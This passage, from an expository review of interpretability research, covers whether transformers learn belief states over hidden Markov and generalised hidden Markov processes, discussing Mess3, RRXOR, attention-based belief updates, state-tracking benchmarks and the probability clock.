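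The comparison is somewhat unfair. A planet's own mass hardly affects its path around a much heavier sun, so the training data give little reason to represent it, whereas the comparison model received the masses directly. But three of the five formulas also omit the distance r, which can be calculated from the positions.

In Othello, the transformer pretrained to predict moves gave matching answers for identical boards no more often than one that started the new task from random weights (scores of 0.703 and 0.708, where 1 is perfect), and it was worse at telling different boards apart. Vafa and colleagues found that the models tend to group boards with the same legal next moves. For example, the boards after the openings C5 and D6 differ by one disc but allow the same three replies. When the researchers fine-tuned a model to output the board itself, it often got some squares wrong, but the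 board it produced still had exactly the right legal moves.

The fine-tuning results are compatible with the probe results, which show that the full board can be read from the activations. Fine-tuning tests which features a model most easily builds on. The network may still predict well, since a transformer can recompute the board from the list of moves at the next turn.

### Distinctions that the data never reward

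A theorem describes what the training loss itself demands. Dalla Riva (2026), in *Task Ecologies and the Evolution of World-Tracking Representations in Large Language Models*, considers a finite list of world states and an encoding that gives each state a code, possibly the same code for several states. A predictor sees the code and the context, but not the state. The lowest loss it can reach is the loss of a predictor that knows the state, plus an excess:

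excess = average over training contexts c of [ Σ_k π_k JS_k(c) ]

Here π_k is the total probability of the states that share code k. JS_k(c) is the Jensen–Shannon divergence between their next-token distributions in context c, which is the entropy of their average minus the average of their entropies. It is zero when the distributions are identical and positive otherwise, so the excess is zero exactly when states with the same code give the same next-token distribution in essentially every training context. Dalla Riva calls such an encoding ecologically veridical, because it is faithful to the world only within the contexts covered by the training data.

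Suppose an encoding merges two equally likely states. In 1% of contexts, one state gives the next token "yes" with probability 0.9 and "no" with 0.1, and the other state reverses these probabilities. In all other contexts, the two states give the same predictions. With the merged encoding, the best prediction in that 1% is even odds, which raises the expected loss by 0.53 bits each time, or about 0.005 bits per token overall. Training therefore pushes the model only slightly toward separating the states. If the 1% of contexts never occurred in training, merging the states would not raise the training loss at all.

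The loss is then the same whether a model keeps the distinction or drops it, so performance on the training data doesn't show which it has done. Among the encodings with no excess, the simplest merges every pair of states that the data never separate. Dalla Riva also shows that with a fixed penalty for each bit of complexity in the encoding, it is best to drop distinctions whose benefit is too small as well. It is an open question whether ordinary training imposes such a penalty strongly enough to matter. The theorem describes the best possible encoding and doesn't prove that training finds it. It also assumes that the encoder knows the world state, which a language model has to infer from the text.

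A model runs into trouble on text where a distinction it has dropped matters. Dalla Riva trained tiny transformers on code in Lisp, a programming language full of nested brackets, and measured how much better they predicted correct code than code with its brackets shuffled. Models trained only on code with the brackets removed predicted both about equally well (a score of −0.002). The score rose to 0.46 when 10% of the training code kept its brackets, and to 0.78 when all of it did. No training example was labeled as balanced or unbalanced.

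## 2024: belief states found in small transformers

In Othello the belief is always at a corner of the simplex, so reading the board from a network's activations can't show whether the network represents uncertainty. Shai and colleagues needed a process whose latent state never becomes certain, but which was simple enough for them to calculate the ideal belief after every possible context. They trained a small transformer on tokens from such a process and looked for the calculated beliefs in its residual stream. They first posted the result on the online forum LessWrong in April 2024, and presented the full paper that December at NeurIPS, a major machine-learning conference.

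### The Mess3 process

Mess3 has three latent states and three tokens, A, B and C. Sarah Marzen, a co-author of the 2024 paper, had defined it with James Crutchfield several years earlier. At each step the process stays in its current state with probability y or moves to either of the other two with probability x each, so y = 1 − 2x. It then emits a token that depends on the state it has arrived in. State 1 favours A, state 2 favours B and state 3 favours C. The favoured token comes with probability α, and each of the others with probability β = (1 − α)/2. In the notation of *Constrained belief updates explain geometric structures in transformer representations* (2025), which traces the geometry to the attention mechanism, the operator for A is

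T^(A) = [αy βx βx; αx βy βx; αx βx βy]

and the operators for B and C follow the same pattern with the states exchanged. Shai and colleagues set x = 0.05 and α = 0.85. The first entry of T^(A) is then 0.765, the probability of staying in state 1 (0.9) times the probability of then emitting an A (0.85). The two entries below it are 0.0425, the other two on the diagonal are 0.0675, and the remaining four are 0.00375.

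The three states are equally common, so the observer starts at (1/3, 1/3, 1/3). If the first token is A, the belief becomes (0.85, 0.075, 0.075), and a second A raises the probability of state 1 to 0.975. After AB, the belief is (0.36, 0.59, 0.05). After BA it is (0.59, 0.36, 0.05), so the belief depends on the order of the tokens as well as how many of each there are. The observer never becomes certain, because the process may always have just moved. Even an endless run of A's leaves the probability of state 1 slightly below 0.99.

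The belief geometry is a fractal because each update shrinks the triangle of possible beliefs. After an A, the belief always lies inside a smaller triangle with corners at about (0.99, 0.005, 0.005), (0.37, 0.59, 0.03) and (0.37, 0.03, 0.59). B and C shrink the full triangle towards the other two corners in the same way, so the fractal is made of three distorted copies of itself, one for each possible latest token.

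With these parameters the copies overlap. After a long run of B's, a single A lowers the probability of state 2 only to 0.57, which puts that belief among those that usually follow a B. Readers who tried to reproduce the picture from the forum post got three separate copies, and matched it only after Shai and colleagues gave them the values of x and α.

A fractal is hard for a probe to reproduce. If a network's activations encoded only the latest token, a probe could produce at most three points, and if they encoded the latest two, at most nine. The probe can match the finer detail only if the activations also reflect older tokens, each with the right influence.

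### From 64 dimensions to a triangle

The transformer had four layers, one attention head per layer, a 64-dimensional residual stream and a context window of ten tokens. Shai and colleagues ran it on all possible input sequences, saved the residual stream h at every position, and used the update rule to calculate the ideal belief η for each context. They then fitted a linear probe, η ≈ W h + b, by ordinary least squares, where W is a 3 × 64 matrix. The three probabilities in each belief sum to 1, and so do the probe's three outputs, so the probe maps the 64-dimensional activations onto a two-dimensional plane.

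In the final layer, that view closely resembles the predicted fractal. The mean squared error is 0.0004, or 0.0003 after the last layer normalisation, so each probability is typically off by two percentage points or less.

One forum reader suspected that the fractal was largely a product of how the picture was drawn, and wrote that a direct linear projection from the residual stream would change their mind. Shai and colleagues replied that the picture was already a linear projection plus a constant offset, and later found that the offset was unnecessary. The reader withdrew the objection.

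As a control, Shai and colleagues also repeated the fit at checkpoints during training. The fractal emerged gradually, and the probe's error fell as the network's predictions improved, so the architecture alone doesn't produce the detail. In another control, they fitted the probe on 20% of the contexts and tested it on the rest, and the error was about the same. The probe was unlikely to fail this test, since it has only 65 adjustable numbers per output and three tokens can form 88,572 sequences of up to ten tokens.

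The last control, which is more informative, kept the same set of beliefs but shuffled them, so that each context received a belief belonging to another context. The refitted probe mapped every activation to the centre of the triangle, which is the best guess when the labels are unrelated to the activations. A linear probe evidently can't produce this fractal from just any set of points.

### Beliefs or next-token probabilities?

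These controls show that the probe found real structure in the activations, but that structure may be simpler than a belief. Another forum reader pointed out that in Mess3 the belief and the next-token distribution are linear transformations of each other. With the parameters above,

P(next token is A) = ηT^(A)1 = 0.114 + 0.659 η_1

and the same formula gives the probabilities of B and C from η_2 and η_3. The set of next-token distributions is the belief fractal shrunk to about 66% of its size, with every detail intact. A linear probe that can read one can read the other equally well. The network has to compute next-token probabilities anyway, because its training loss scores them, so Mess3 can't show that it represents anything more.

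The good fit still wasn't guaranteed. The inputs to a transformer's final softmax are the logarithms of the next-token probabilities (up to a shared constant), and these are linear in the last layer's activations. Beliefs in Mess3, however, are linear in the probabilities themselves. A linear map from the logarithms might still approximate the beliefs fairly well, so this only partly answers the objection.

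To separate the two explanations, Shai and colleagues needed a process in which different beliefs give the same next-token distribution. They used Random-Random-XOR (RRXOR), which repeatedly emits two random bits followed by their exclusive or (XOR), which is 1 if the bits differ and 0 if they match. It has five latent states: one before the first random bit, two after it (one for each value of the bit), and two after the second (one for each value of the upcoming XOR). No two tokens are correlated, so seeing a single token doesn't help an observer predict the next one without knowing where the cycle began. After the context 00, however, the probability of a 1 falls from 1/2 to 1/3.

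The observer can hold 36 different beliefs about RRXOR, and many of them give the same probabilities for the next token. Suppose the observer knows that the process has just emitted its first random bit. Whether that bit was 0 or 1, the next token is equally likely to be 0 or 1. But if the next token is 1, the one after it will be 1 in the first case and 0 in the second. A predictor that merged the two cases would lose a full bit on that later token, as it would if it merged the contexts 10 and 01 in the Zero-One-Random process.

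Shai and colleagues again found the belief geometry with a linear probe, but this time only by using the concatenated activations of all layers. For each pair of belief states, they measured the distance between the probe's outputs, between the true beliefs, and between the next-token distributions. Distances between the outputs matched distances between true beliefs with an R² of 0.95, but matched distances between next-token distributions with an R² of only 0.31. In Mess3, both matches were close, as the algebra requires.

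The contrast between 0.95 and 0.31 is weaker evidence than it looks. Shai and colleagues fitted the probe to the true beliefs, so its outputs will have the right distances whenever the fit is good. With a perfect fit, the first number would be 1 and the second would depend only on the process, not the network. The probe's success is stronger evidence against the next-token explanation, because if the activations held only next-token probabilities, no probe could separate beliefs that share them.

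The original forum post reported results only for Mess3. About 600 days after publishing it with colleagues, Adam Shai wrote that he wished it had included RRXOR, which tests the theory more directly. He added that a team at Simplex, the research organisation that grew out of this work, was testing the theory and its experiments, including whether networks represent the far future as well as the next token.

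### Why one layer is not enough

The probe works well on individual layers of the Mess3 network, including the last, but not on any single layer of the RRXOR network. Shai and colleagues argue that it fails on RRXOR's last layer because the unembedding needs only the next-token probabilities, so by that point the network can discard any distinction that doesn't affect them. Mess3 has no such distinctions, because different beliefs always give different predictions.

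This doesn't explain why the earlier layers fail too. The network probably hasn't finished computing the belief state in the early layers and has begun to discard parts of it in the later ones, so no layer contains all of it. Shai and colleagues cite a similar pattern from *Future Lens* (2023), in which Koyena Pal and colleagues found that the residual stream predicts far-future tokens best in the middle layers.

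A transformer can work this way because later positions use attention to read from every layer of earlier ones. A distinction missing from the last layer at one position may still be available at the next. The theorem about what a good predictor must remember doesn't apply directly to transformers, so Shai and colleagues use it as the basis for a hypothesis that the information must be present somewhere across the layers at each position.

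A probe on the joined layers can also combine a partial result from layer 1 with another from layer 3, even if the network never does. The extra inputs make it easier for the probe to fit noise, too. RRXOR can produce only about a thousand different sequences of up to ten tokens, and a probe on four joined layers has at least 257 adjustable numbers per output. Such a probe could explain roughly a quarter of the variance in random labels. That is far too little to account for the result, but the margin is much smaller than in Mess3.

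### Surprise, and use

Some forum readers found the result unsurprising. One argued that it follows from the good regulator theorem, a result from cybernetics which says roughly that anything that controls or predicts a system as well as possible must contain a model of it. In a hidden Markov model, the reader wrote, that model can only be the probability distribution over latent states. Shai and colleagues answered that the geometry they found reflects the process of inferring the structure of the generating process. They distinguished this from the two things people usually expect to find, which are that structure itself and the next-token probabilities that the loss rewards. For Mess3, the objection about linear transformations applies to their claim that the geometry is not that of the next-token probabilities.

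Another reader gave a better reason for surprise. The theorem doesn't specify how the network should store the distribution, so it could be scrambled in a way that no linear probe could undo. Shai and colleagues mention a transformer, with weights chosen by hand by Rick Goldstein, that predicts RRXOR perfectly but doesn't represent the belief geometry linearly. Training therefore produced a linear representation that the task didn't require, and results from recurrent networks suggest that this isn't unique to transformers.

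Another question on the forum was whether the network uses the belief. If someone changed the activations so that the probe decoded a different belief, would the network's next-token predictions change to match? Shai and colleagues replied that they hadn't tried this but wanted to. They also hadn't tested whether the network moves from one belief to the next by anything like the update rule. The post claimed that "LLMs learn more than a world model", meaning that they also learn to update beliefs about the current state, but the probe couldn't establish this.

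Mess3 is well suited to testing whether a network uses the belief that a probe finds, because the correct prediction is known for any inserted belief. For the belief (0.5, 0.5, 0), the network should give A and B probabilities of 0.443 each and C a probability of 0.114. *Pretty Linear Liars* (2026) uses the original trained network as a test case for this reason. Its full title gives the conclusion that unregularised probes favour "intervention-unfaithful features". A probe is unregularised if its fit carries no penalty for large weights, as in the 2024 regression. Such a probe can use any direction that happens to correlate with the belief, including directions that barely affect the unembedding's output. Moving the activations along one of those directions won't change the prediction as it should. The 2024 probe's high accuracy therefore doesn't show that the network relies on the probe's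 directions.

### What longer training changes

The 2024 controls compared only a few points in training. Farrugia-Roberts (2026), in *Structure and Scale in Simplicial Sequence Modelling*, tracked the same kind of network much more closely. He trained 16 networks, each with four layers and about 142,000 weights, on Mess3 with the same parameters as the original experiment. Each network trained for 10 million steps, ten times as long as in that experiment. Every batch contained freshly generated sequences, so the networks couldn't improve by memorising old ones.

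Farrugia-Roberts tracked two quantities on held-out sequences: the excess loss (the network's loss minus the ideal observer's) and the mean squared error of a linear probe that reads beliefs from the final layer. After a brief initial period, both fell smoothly and roughly as power laws, so each tenfold increase in training reduced each by a roughly constant factor. The fractal also became sharper. These results support the 2024 finding and show that it didn't depend on one lucky run. He acknowledges that they don't show that better beliefs cause better predictions. The two are especially hard to separate in Mess3.

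He then trained one network for 100 million steps. The probe's error fell for about the first 30 million steps, then rose and began to level off. If the network had been approaching the ideal beliefs, the error should have kept falling towards zero.

Farrugia-Roberts suggests that the network is approaching something slightly different. Earlier theoretical work indicates that a transformer of finite size can't compute the exact Bayesian belief, so training may lead to the nearest workable substitute. Let r(n) be the network's representation after n steps, r* the representation it is approaching, and r* + δ the one that would encode the ideal beliefs. If the squared distance from r(n) to r* shrinks as A n^(−E), for some positive constants A and E, the squared error measured against the ideal beliefs is

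A n^(−E) − 2(r(n) − r*)·δ + ‖δ‖²

Early in training the first term dominates, and the error looks like a power law. In the end only ‖δ‖² is left, so the error is constant. In between, the network may pass close to the ideal beliefs on its way to r*. For example, a point moving from 1 towards 0 on a number line gets closer to 0.1, reaches it, and then moves away.

Farrugia-Roberts devised this explanation after seeing the error turn upwards at about 50 million steps, and correctly predicted that it would level off. But a simple version of the model, in which the angle between δ and r(n) − r* stays constant, didn't fit the measured curve. The long run also trained only one network, so the later rise may not be typical.

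If the explanation is right, the belief states that Shai and colleagues found are close approximations to the ideal observer's, and more training won't make them exact. A larger network might end up closer to the ideal, since it could represent finer distinctions. Farrugia-Roberts varied only the length of training and left the number of layers and the width of the residual stream for later work.

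## How attention approximates a step-by-step belief update

Bayesian updating goes through a text one token at a time, because each new belief depends on the one before it. A transformer layer processes all positions at once, so when it computes its output at one position, its own output at the previous position isn't available yet. Mozer, Siddiqui and Liu (2026) point out in *The Topological Trouble With Transformers* that if a network updates a state token by token, each new state must sit at least one layer deeper than the last, and the network eventually runs out of layers. A four-layer transformer could make about four such updates. Yet the four-layer networks trained on Mess3 represent beliefs about contexts of ten tokens, so they must compute those beliefs in some other way.

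### Does a transformer need to store a belief?

A transformer might avoid the problem by not storing a belief, since it can reread the context at every position, unlike a recurrent network. *Relational Attention for Data-Efficient Language Modeling* (2026) notes that a transformer therefore has no inherent pressure to compress the context into a single summary.

The theory implies that a network with the lowest possible loss makes the same predictions as the ideal observer in every context that occurs. But when two contexts differ only in what they imply about later tokens, the activations needn't reflect that difference until the network has to predict those tokens.

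In *The Belief State Transformer*, Hu, Ahn and colleagues (2024) prove that a network can predict every next token perfectly even if the vector it passes to its output stage is not a belief state. They call a vector a belief state if one can sample the whole future from it without looking at the context again. In the Zero-One-Random process, for example, the vector could be the same after 10 and after 01, since the next token has even odds in both cases. The network would distinguish the two contexts at the next position by attending to the earlier tokens again. Training a network to predict several future tokens separately doesn't guarantee a belief state either, because separate predictions don't capture how the tokens depend on each other. Two independent coin tosses and one toss reported twice have the same odds at each position, but the repeated toss always gives two matching results.

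The theorem covers only the final vector, so a belief could still be present in earlier layers. It also proves only what is possible, and training may produce something different. To encourage a compact belief, *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models* (2025) changes the training by adding a small network that must predict the transformer's next final-layer vector from the current one and the next token. If this network succeeds, the final-layer vector can be updated without the earlier context, so the theorem about recurrent networks applies to it.

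### One correction for each token

In *Constrained belief updates explain geometric structures in transformer representations*, Mateusz Piotrowski and colleagues worked out how an ordinary transformer could build the belief geometry. They trained single-layer transformers on Mess3 with many settings of its two parameters, x and α. The parameter x is the probability of moving to each of the other two states, and α is the probability that a state emits its favoured token. They then examined the residual stream after attention and again after the MLP.

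Attention adds the following vector to the residual stream at position d:

Σ_s A_(d,s) v_s

The sum runs over positions s from 1 to d. A_(d,s) is the attention weight that position d gives to position s, and v_s is the value vector, the content that the attention head copies from position s. In the first layer, no information has yet moved between positions, so v_s can depend only on the token at position s and on the position itself, not on any other token.

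Piotrowski and colleagues asked what a belief update would look like under that restriction, and proposed

r_d = π + Σ_s (π T^{|z_s} T^{d−s} − π)

Here r_d is the constrained belief after d tokens, z_s is the token at position s, and π is the stationary distribution, the belief of an observer who has read nothing. The product π T^{|z_s} is the belief of an observer who starts from π and reads only z_s, which by the exact rule is πT^(z_s) / (πT^(z_s)1). Multiplying a belief by T, the sum of all the operators, moves it forward one step without reading a token, and multiplying by T^{d−s} does this d − s times to bring the belief up to the present. Subtracting π leaves the change due to that one token. The formula adds up these changes, each calculated as if the observer had read only that token.

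In Mess3, each multiplication by T shrinks a belief's deviation from π by a factor of 1 − 3x, without changing its direction. With x = 0.15 the factor is 0.55, so the influence of a token declines with distance as follows:

| Tokens back | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Relative influence | 1 | 0.55 | 0.30 | 0.17 | 0.09 | 0.05 |

When α = 0.6, a single A changes the belief from π = (1/3, 1/3, 1/3) to (0.6, 0.2, 0.2), so its correction is (0.267, −0.133, −0.133). The correction for a single B is (−0.133, 0.267, −0.133). For the context AB, the formula adds 0.55 times A's correction and all of B's to π, which gives (0.35, 0.53, 0.13). The exact belief is (0.32, 0.51, 0.17).

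(The main text of the paper defines T^{|z} by normalising each row of T^(z) separately. For Mess3 this isn't equivalent to the exact rule: with these parameters the corrections point in the same directions but are about 30% smaller. The paper's appendix also gives the exact form.)

### The same parts in the trained network

Each correction is a direction multiplied by a decay factor. In an attention head, a token's value vector gives the direction and its attention weight gives the decay. In the network trained with x = 0.15 and α = 0.6, the value vectors form three clusters, one for each token, at the corners of a triangle. The attention weights hardly depend on which tokens are present, and fall with distance n roughly as (1 − 3x)^n.

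Attention weights must sum to one, and position 2 has only one earlier token to attend to, so the first token gets more attention from its successor than later tokens get from theirs. The theory predicts that the first token's value vector should be shorter to compensate for this apparent error, and it is. However, the embeddings at the first two positions point in the opposite direction from the one predicted, though they lie along the predicted lines, and Piotrowski and colleagues have no explanation for this.

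They found these patterns mostly with PCA. Because PCA doesn't use the calculated beliefs as labels, it is less likely than a probe fitted to those beliefs to have created the match. In some cases, though, they rotated the axes slightly to line up with the theory.

### When influence changes sign

If x is greater than 1/3, the factor 1 − 3x is negative. For example, at x = 0.5 the process never stays in the same state, so an A is evidence that the process is in state 1 now and evidence against state 1 one step later. The relative influence of a token over successive steps is 1, −0.5, 0.25, −0.125 and so on.

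A single attention head can't reproduce this pattern, because attention weights are never negative. With one head, the trained network got the geometry wrong and predicted worse. Adding a second head fixed both problems. The two heads' value vectors for the same token point in opposite directions, so one head adds evidence for a state and the other adds evidence against it. In the idealised solution, one head handles tokens an even number of steps back and the other those an odd number back. One layer with two heads was enough to predict well at all the parameter settings tested.

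The factor 1 − 3x is an eigenvalue of T, which means that T scales vectors in certain directions by this amount. The only other eigenvalue for Mess3 is 1, so a single rate of decay is enough. A process with several different eigenvalues would need several rates, and different heads could handle different rates. However, the close match between theory and network no longer holds when the first layer has many heads.

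### Why attention produces a different fractal

The sum of corrections is equivalent to a step-by-step rule in which the new constrained belief's deviation from π is the old deviation multiplied by 1 − 3x, plus the new token's correction. Attention gets the same result without carrying out these steps. The constrained beliefs form a fractal made of three smaller copies of itself, each the same shape as the whole. In the true belief geometry the copies are distorted, because Bayes' rule divides by the probability of the new token, which depends on the observer's previous belief.

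The difference shows up when evidence repeats. With x = 0.15 and α = 0.6, the probabilities of state 1 are:

| Context | Exact belief | Constrained belief |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| AA | 0.73 | 0.75 |
| AAA | 0.79 | 0.83 |
| endless A's | 0.82 | 0.93 |

In the constrained version, the latest A adds 0.267 however confident the observer already is. With the parameters of the 2024 experiment (x = 0.05, α = 0.85), the context AA gives state 1 a value of 1.29 and the other two states −0.14 each, so the result isn't a probability distribution. Piotrowski and colleagues found that the formula matched the activations best for α between 0.2 and 0.6, with growing deviations outside that range. Simplex describes the match as good but not perfect.

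The MLP corrects much of this error by reshaping the cloud of points, although it can't collect more evidence from other tokens. It stretches some regions and compresses others while keeping distinct regions apart, and the resulting points closely match the true belief geometry. Nobody has yet written down the function it computes. According to the published version of the paper, later layers in deeper networks refine the first layer's result.

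Correcting the sum afterwards doesn't work for RRXOR, because the sum lacks the necessary information. A single bit changes the belief about the present state, but the change vanishes one step later because a bit in this process is informative only in combination with others. Every earlier token therefore contributes exactly zero to the sum. Transformers still learn RRXOR, so they must combine tokens in a way that the constrained formula leaves out.

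### What extra layers buy

One such way uses the fact that matrix products can be grouped freely. To find the belief after four tokens, a network can multiply the first two operators together and the last two together at the same time, then multiply the results:

T^(a)T^(b)T^(c)T^(d) = (T^(a)T^(b)) (T^(c)T^(d))

Each further layer doubles the number of tokens covered, so L layers can cover 2^L tokens, and seven are enough for 128. But at each position the network has to store a matrix that maps any starting belief to a later one, rather than just a belief. With three latent states, this takes nine numbers instead of three.

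*On Limitation of Transformer for Learning HMMs* (Hu, Liu and Jin, 2024) proves that transformers of this depth can approximate the beliefs. For HMMs whose latent state moves deterministically, the network needs only a modest number of digits of precision. When the state moves randomly, the products shrink exponentially with length, so the proof requires digits in proportion to the length of the text, and extra MLP layers for the final division. If a widely believed conjecture in complexity theory is true, no transformer of fixed depth and reasonable size and precision can track every HMM at every length.

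Their experiments compared transformers of one to seven layers with a single-layer recurrent network, on sequences of up to 120 tokens. The recurrent network learned faster in every task and ended at least as accurate. How much depth the transformers needed varied with the process:

- For randomly generated HMMs, which soon forget their past, a fixed small number of layers was enough at any length tested.
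- For most processes with long memories, the length that a transformer could handle grew roughly as 2^L or faster.
- In one process that seldom revealed its latent state, no transformer learned to predict the revealed state even in short sequences, though the recurrent network did.

The first result makes sense because a token's influence can decay quickly. In Mess3 with x = 0.15, a token ten steps back has a relative influence of only 0.0025. *Transformers as Multi-task Learners* (2025) proves more generally that, under suitable conditions, a belief calculated from only the most recent tokens comes close to the full one. *The Bayesian Geometry of Transformer Attention* (2025) reports that, within a small transformer's training length of 20 tokens, the entropy of its output differed from the exact value by only 0.000075 bits on average. This tests only the output, and different beliefs can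 have the same entropy.

Trained networks seem to use the doubling scheme. Li, Guo and Andreas (2025), in *(How) Do Language Models Track State?*, trained language models to track the order of three or five objects through up to 100 rearrangements. Using activation patching and probes, they found that the stretch of text summarised at a position grew exponentially from layer to layer, and they found no sign of step-by-step updating. Some models also used a shortcut of first computing whether the total number of swaps was odd or even, which rules out half the possible orders. Both kinds of model were accurate up to about the training length and then failed abruptly, and those with the shortcut generally did worse on longer sequences.

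A transformer can compute the correct state too deep in the network for it to be useful. Mozer and colleagues describe a 2025 exchange in which Gemini 2.5 Flash was told that Fred had taken his fishing pole to "the bank". It gave advice on footwear for a river bank, then said he would very likely find a cash machine there. Their explanation is that a model may work out the meaning of "bank" only in its deeper layers, where the shallow layers at later positions can't read it. Newer models make this mistake much less often. Written reasoning can help because a model that writes its conclusion down as tokens can process it again from the first layer. Hu, Liu and Jin got a similar benefit by feeding a transformer's output back in every 8 or 12 tokens, which let networks of three and four layers handle sequences of length 60.

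Tracking a state exactly over long inputs is still difficult in late 2026. *A Fine-Grained Hierarchy and Benchmark for State Tracking in Language Models* (2026) tests models on lists of changes to variables, where nothing is random and an ideal observer is always certain of the state. Transformers trained on lists of up to 256 changes could not fully learn the hardest version, in which variables swap values, even at the training lengths. Recurrent networks learned it at those lengths, and on the three easier versions they stayed accurate up to 64,000 changes. Claude Opus 5.5, Gemini 3.8 Flash and two versions of GPT-6 did well when each change set a variable to a given value. When changes added to a variable's current value or swapped two variables, all four models fell to chance at input lengths between 10,000 and 64,000 tokens.

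## Generalised hidden Markov models: beliefs that are not probability distributions

The update rule η' = ηT^(x) / (ηT^(x)1) does not require the entries of η to be probabilities. It only requires ηT^(x)1 to be a probability, because that is the probability of the next token. In the processes described so far, the entries were probabilities of latent states, so every belief lay in a simplex. The research group Simplex traces this restriction to the latent states of an HMM being mutually exclusive. However, a residual stream can hold any real numbers, and for some processes a vector of three numbers is enough for optimal prediction, even though no HMM with a finite number of latent states is.

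### The conditions on the operators

A generalised hidden Markov model (GHMM) has a starting vector η_0, a square matrix T^(x) for each token and a column vector 1. It gives sequences their probabilities in the same way as an HMM:

P(x_1 x_2 … x_n) = η_0 T^(x_1) T^(x_2) … T^(x_n) 1

Riechers, Elliott and Shai (2025), in *Neural networks leverage nominally quantum and post-quantum representations*, set three conditions:

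- η_0 1 = 1, so the starting vector is normalised.
- T1 = 1, where T is the sum of all the operators, so the probabilities of the possible next tokens always add up to 1.
- The formula above never gives a negative number, whatever the sequence.

In an HMM, 1 is a column of ones and no entry of any matrix is negative, so the third condition holds automatically. A GHMM may have negative entries, as long as they never make the probability of a sequence negative. The updated η is then a predictive vector, which still determines the probability of every future sequence but may have entries that are negative or greater than 1.

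Checking the first two conditions takes a few sums. The third covers infinitely many sequences, and no algorithm can decide, for every set of matrices, whether it holds, according to *Quantum learning of classical stochastic processes* (Monràs and Winter, 2014). People who estimate operators from data run into this problem in practice. In *Observable operator models for discrete stochastic time series*, Jaeger (2000) works through his learning method by hand on a sequence of 20 tokens, and the resulting model gives the sequence babab a slightly negative probability. Jaeger writes in *An OOM Tutorial* that every researcher he knows in the field "has burnt lots of lifetime on this problem".

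The tutorial traces the history of these models from 1957, when mathematicians began asking how to tell whether two HMMs describe the same process. They eventually found the answer by embedding HMMs in this larger class. In 1961 Marcel-Paul Schützenberger introduced an equivalent object in automata theory, now usually called a weighted automaton. In 1997 Upper and Jaeger independently discovered that one can learn such models by estimating linear operators. Upper called them generalised hidden Markov models, while Jaeger called them observable operator models because each observed token acts as an operator on the state. In 2001 Littman, Sutton and Singh introduced predictive state representations, which describe the state of an agent's surroundings by the probabilities of chosen future observations. Control theorists call generalised HMMs quasi-realisations, as *Reinforcement learning for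 quantum processes with memory* (2026) notes, though it uses Jaeger's term.

### The probability clock

Jaeger's best-known example has two tokens, a and b, and a vector with three entries. Here 1 is a column of ones. With c = cos 1 and s = sin 1, where the angle is one radian (about 57°), the operator for a is

T^(a) = ½ [1 0 0; 0 c −s; 0 s c]

It rotates the last two entries by one radian and then halves the whole vector. The operator for b turns every vector into a multiple of (0.75, 0, 0.25), which is also the starting vector, so each b resets the process. After n a's in a row, η is (3, sin n, cos n) divided by the sum of those three numbers, and

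P(next token is a) = ½ × (3 + sin(n+1) + cos(n+1)) / (3 + sin n + cos n)

The probability rises and falls as the vector turns:

| a's since the last b | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P(next token is a) | 0.55 | 0.40 | 0.31 | 0.37 | 0.73 | 0.79 | 0.60 | 0.44 |

A full turn takes about 6.3 tokens. After four a's the predictive vector is (1.89, −0.48, −0.41), which cannot be a probability distribution because it has negative entries, but the prediction computed from it is still a valid probability, 0.73.

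An HMM could produce the same tokens by counting the a's since the last b, but it would need a separate state for every count. No finite HMM can produce them. Dividing η by its first entry instead of its sum makes the update for a an exact rotation of a plane. If a finite HMM existed, Jaeger's theorem implies that this rotation would map some polygon containing the reachable points into itself. A rotation preserves area, so it would have to map the polygon exactly onto itself, taking corners to corners. But one radian is an irrational fraction of a full turn, so no corner ever returns to its starting place, and the polygon would need infinitely many corners. If the angle were a rational fraction of a full turn, a finite HMM would exist, but it would need at least as many states as the number of steps the rotation takes to return to its start.

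The example had a flaw that nobody noticed for twelve years. *An improved probability clock* (Jaeger, 2012) reports that Mingjie Zhao pointed out that the same starting vector fails for some other angles. For example, when the rotation is close to half a turn, the formula can give a "probability" of nearly 1.4. Starting from (0.9, 0, 0.1) avoids the problem at every angle.

### Classical, quantum and general models

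Riechers and colleagues distinguish the classes of processes that finite HMMs, finite quantum systems and finite GHMMs can generate. Each class strictly contains the one before it. The restriction to finite models matters because an HMM with infinitely many states can generate any process.

The classes differ in the shape of the region that contains the beliefs. For an HMM, the region is a simplex with one corner for each latent state. For a qubit, the smallest quantum system, it is a ball. Every point on the ball's surface is a state of certainty, so a qubit has a continuum of such states, while an HMM has finitely many. Measuring the qubit produces a random token and moves the belief by a rule of the same form as the update above. A GHMM also allows other convex regions.

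"Quantum" here refers to the mathematics of the representation, not the hardware. The tokens are ordinary data, the networks run on ordinary chips, and three real numbers can describe the state of a qubit. This doesn't allow neural networks to replace quantum computers, because a quantum model with a d-dimensional state space needs up to d² dimensions as a GHMM, and d doubles with every added qubit. Riechers and colleagues estimate that imitating the roughly 4,000 error-corrected qubits needed to break RSA encryption would take about 2^4001 neurons, more than there are atoms in the observable universe.

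The probability clock belongs to the middle class. *Learning Hidden Quantum Markov Models* (2017) gives a two-state quantum model for a later version of it, and finds that HMMs have trouble fitting the data it generates. The FRDN process, from papers by Fox and Rubin (1968) and Dharmadhikari and Nadkarni (1970), has no finite HMM either. *Quantum theory in finite dimension cannot explain every general process with finite memory* (Fanizza, Lumbreras and Winter, 2022) shows that it also has a small quantum model.

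Fanizza and colleagues constructed a process that lies outside the quantum class too, which Riechers and colleagues later named Moon. It has three tokens (a, b and c) and a belief vector with three entries. Token a resets the vector. After that, the vector depends only on a number s, which rises by 1 with each b and falls by 0.69 with each c (with the parameters Riechers and colleagues used). The probability of another a is zero straight after an a, 0.06 after ab, 0.09 after ac and 0.31 after acc. Before normalisation the vector is (e^s, −1 − s, −1), so the reachable vectors lie densely along an exponential curve. Finitely many polynomial inequalities can describe the region of beliefs for any finite quantum model, but they cannot describe an exponential curve. Fanizza and colleagues prove that the process allows only one region, the one this curve bounds, so no finite quantum model can generate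 the process.

### What trained networks represent

Riechers and colleagues trained neural networks on Mess3, Moon, FRDN and a process of their own called Bloch Walk. A single qubit can generate Bloch Walk, but no finite HMM can. Its belief is a point (b_x, b_z) on a disk, a slice through the qubit's ball, and the four tokens have these probabilities:

P(0) = 0.25 + 0.069 b_z, P(1) = 0.25 − 0.069 b_z, P(2) = 0.25 + 0.069 b_x, P(3) = 0.25 − 0.069 b_x

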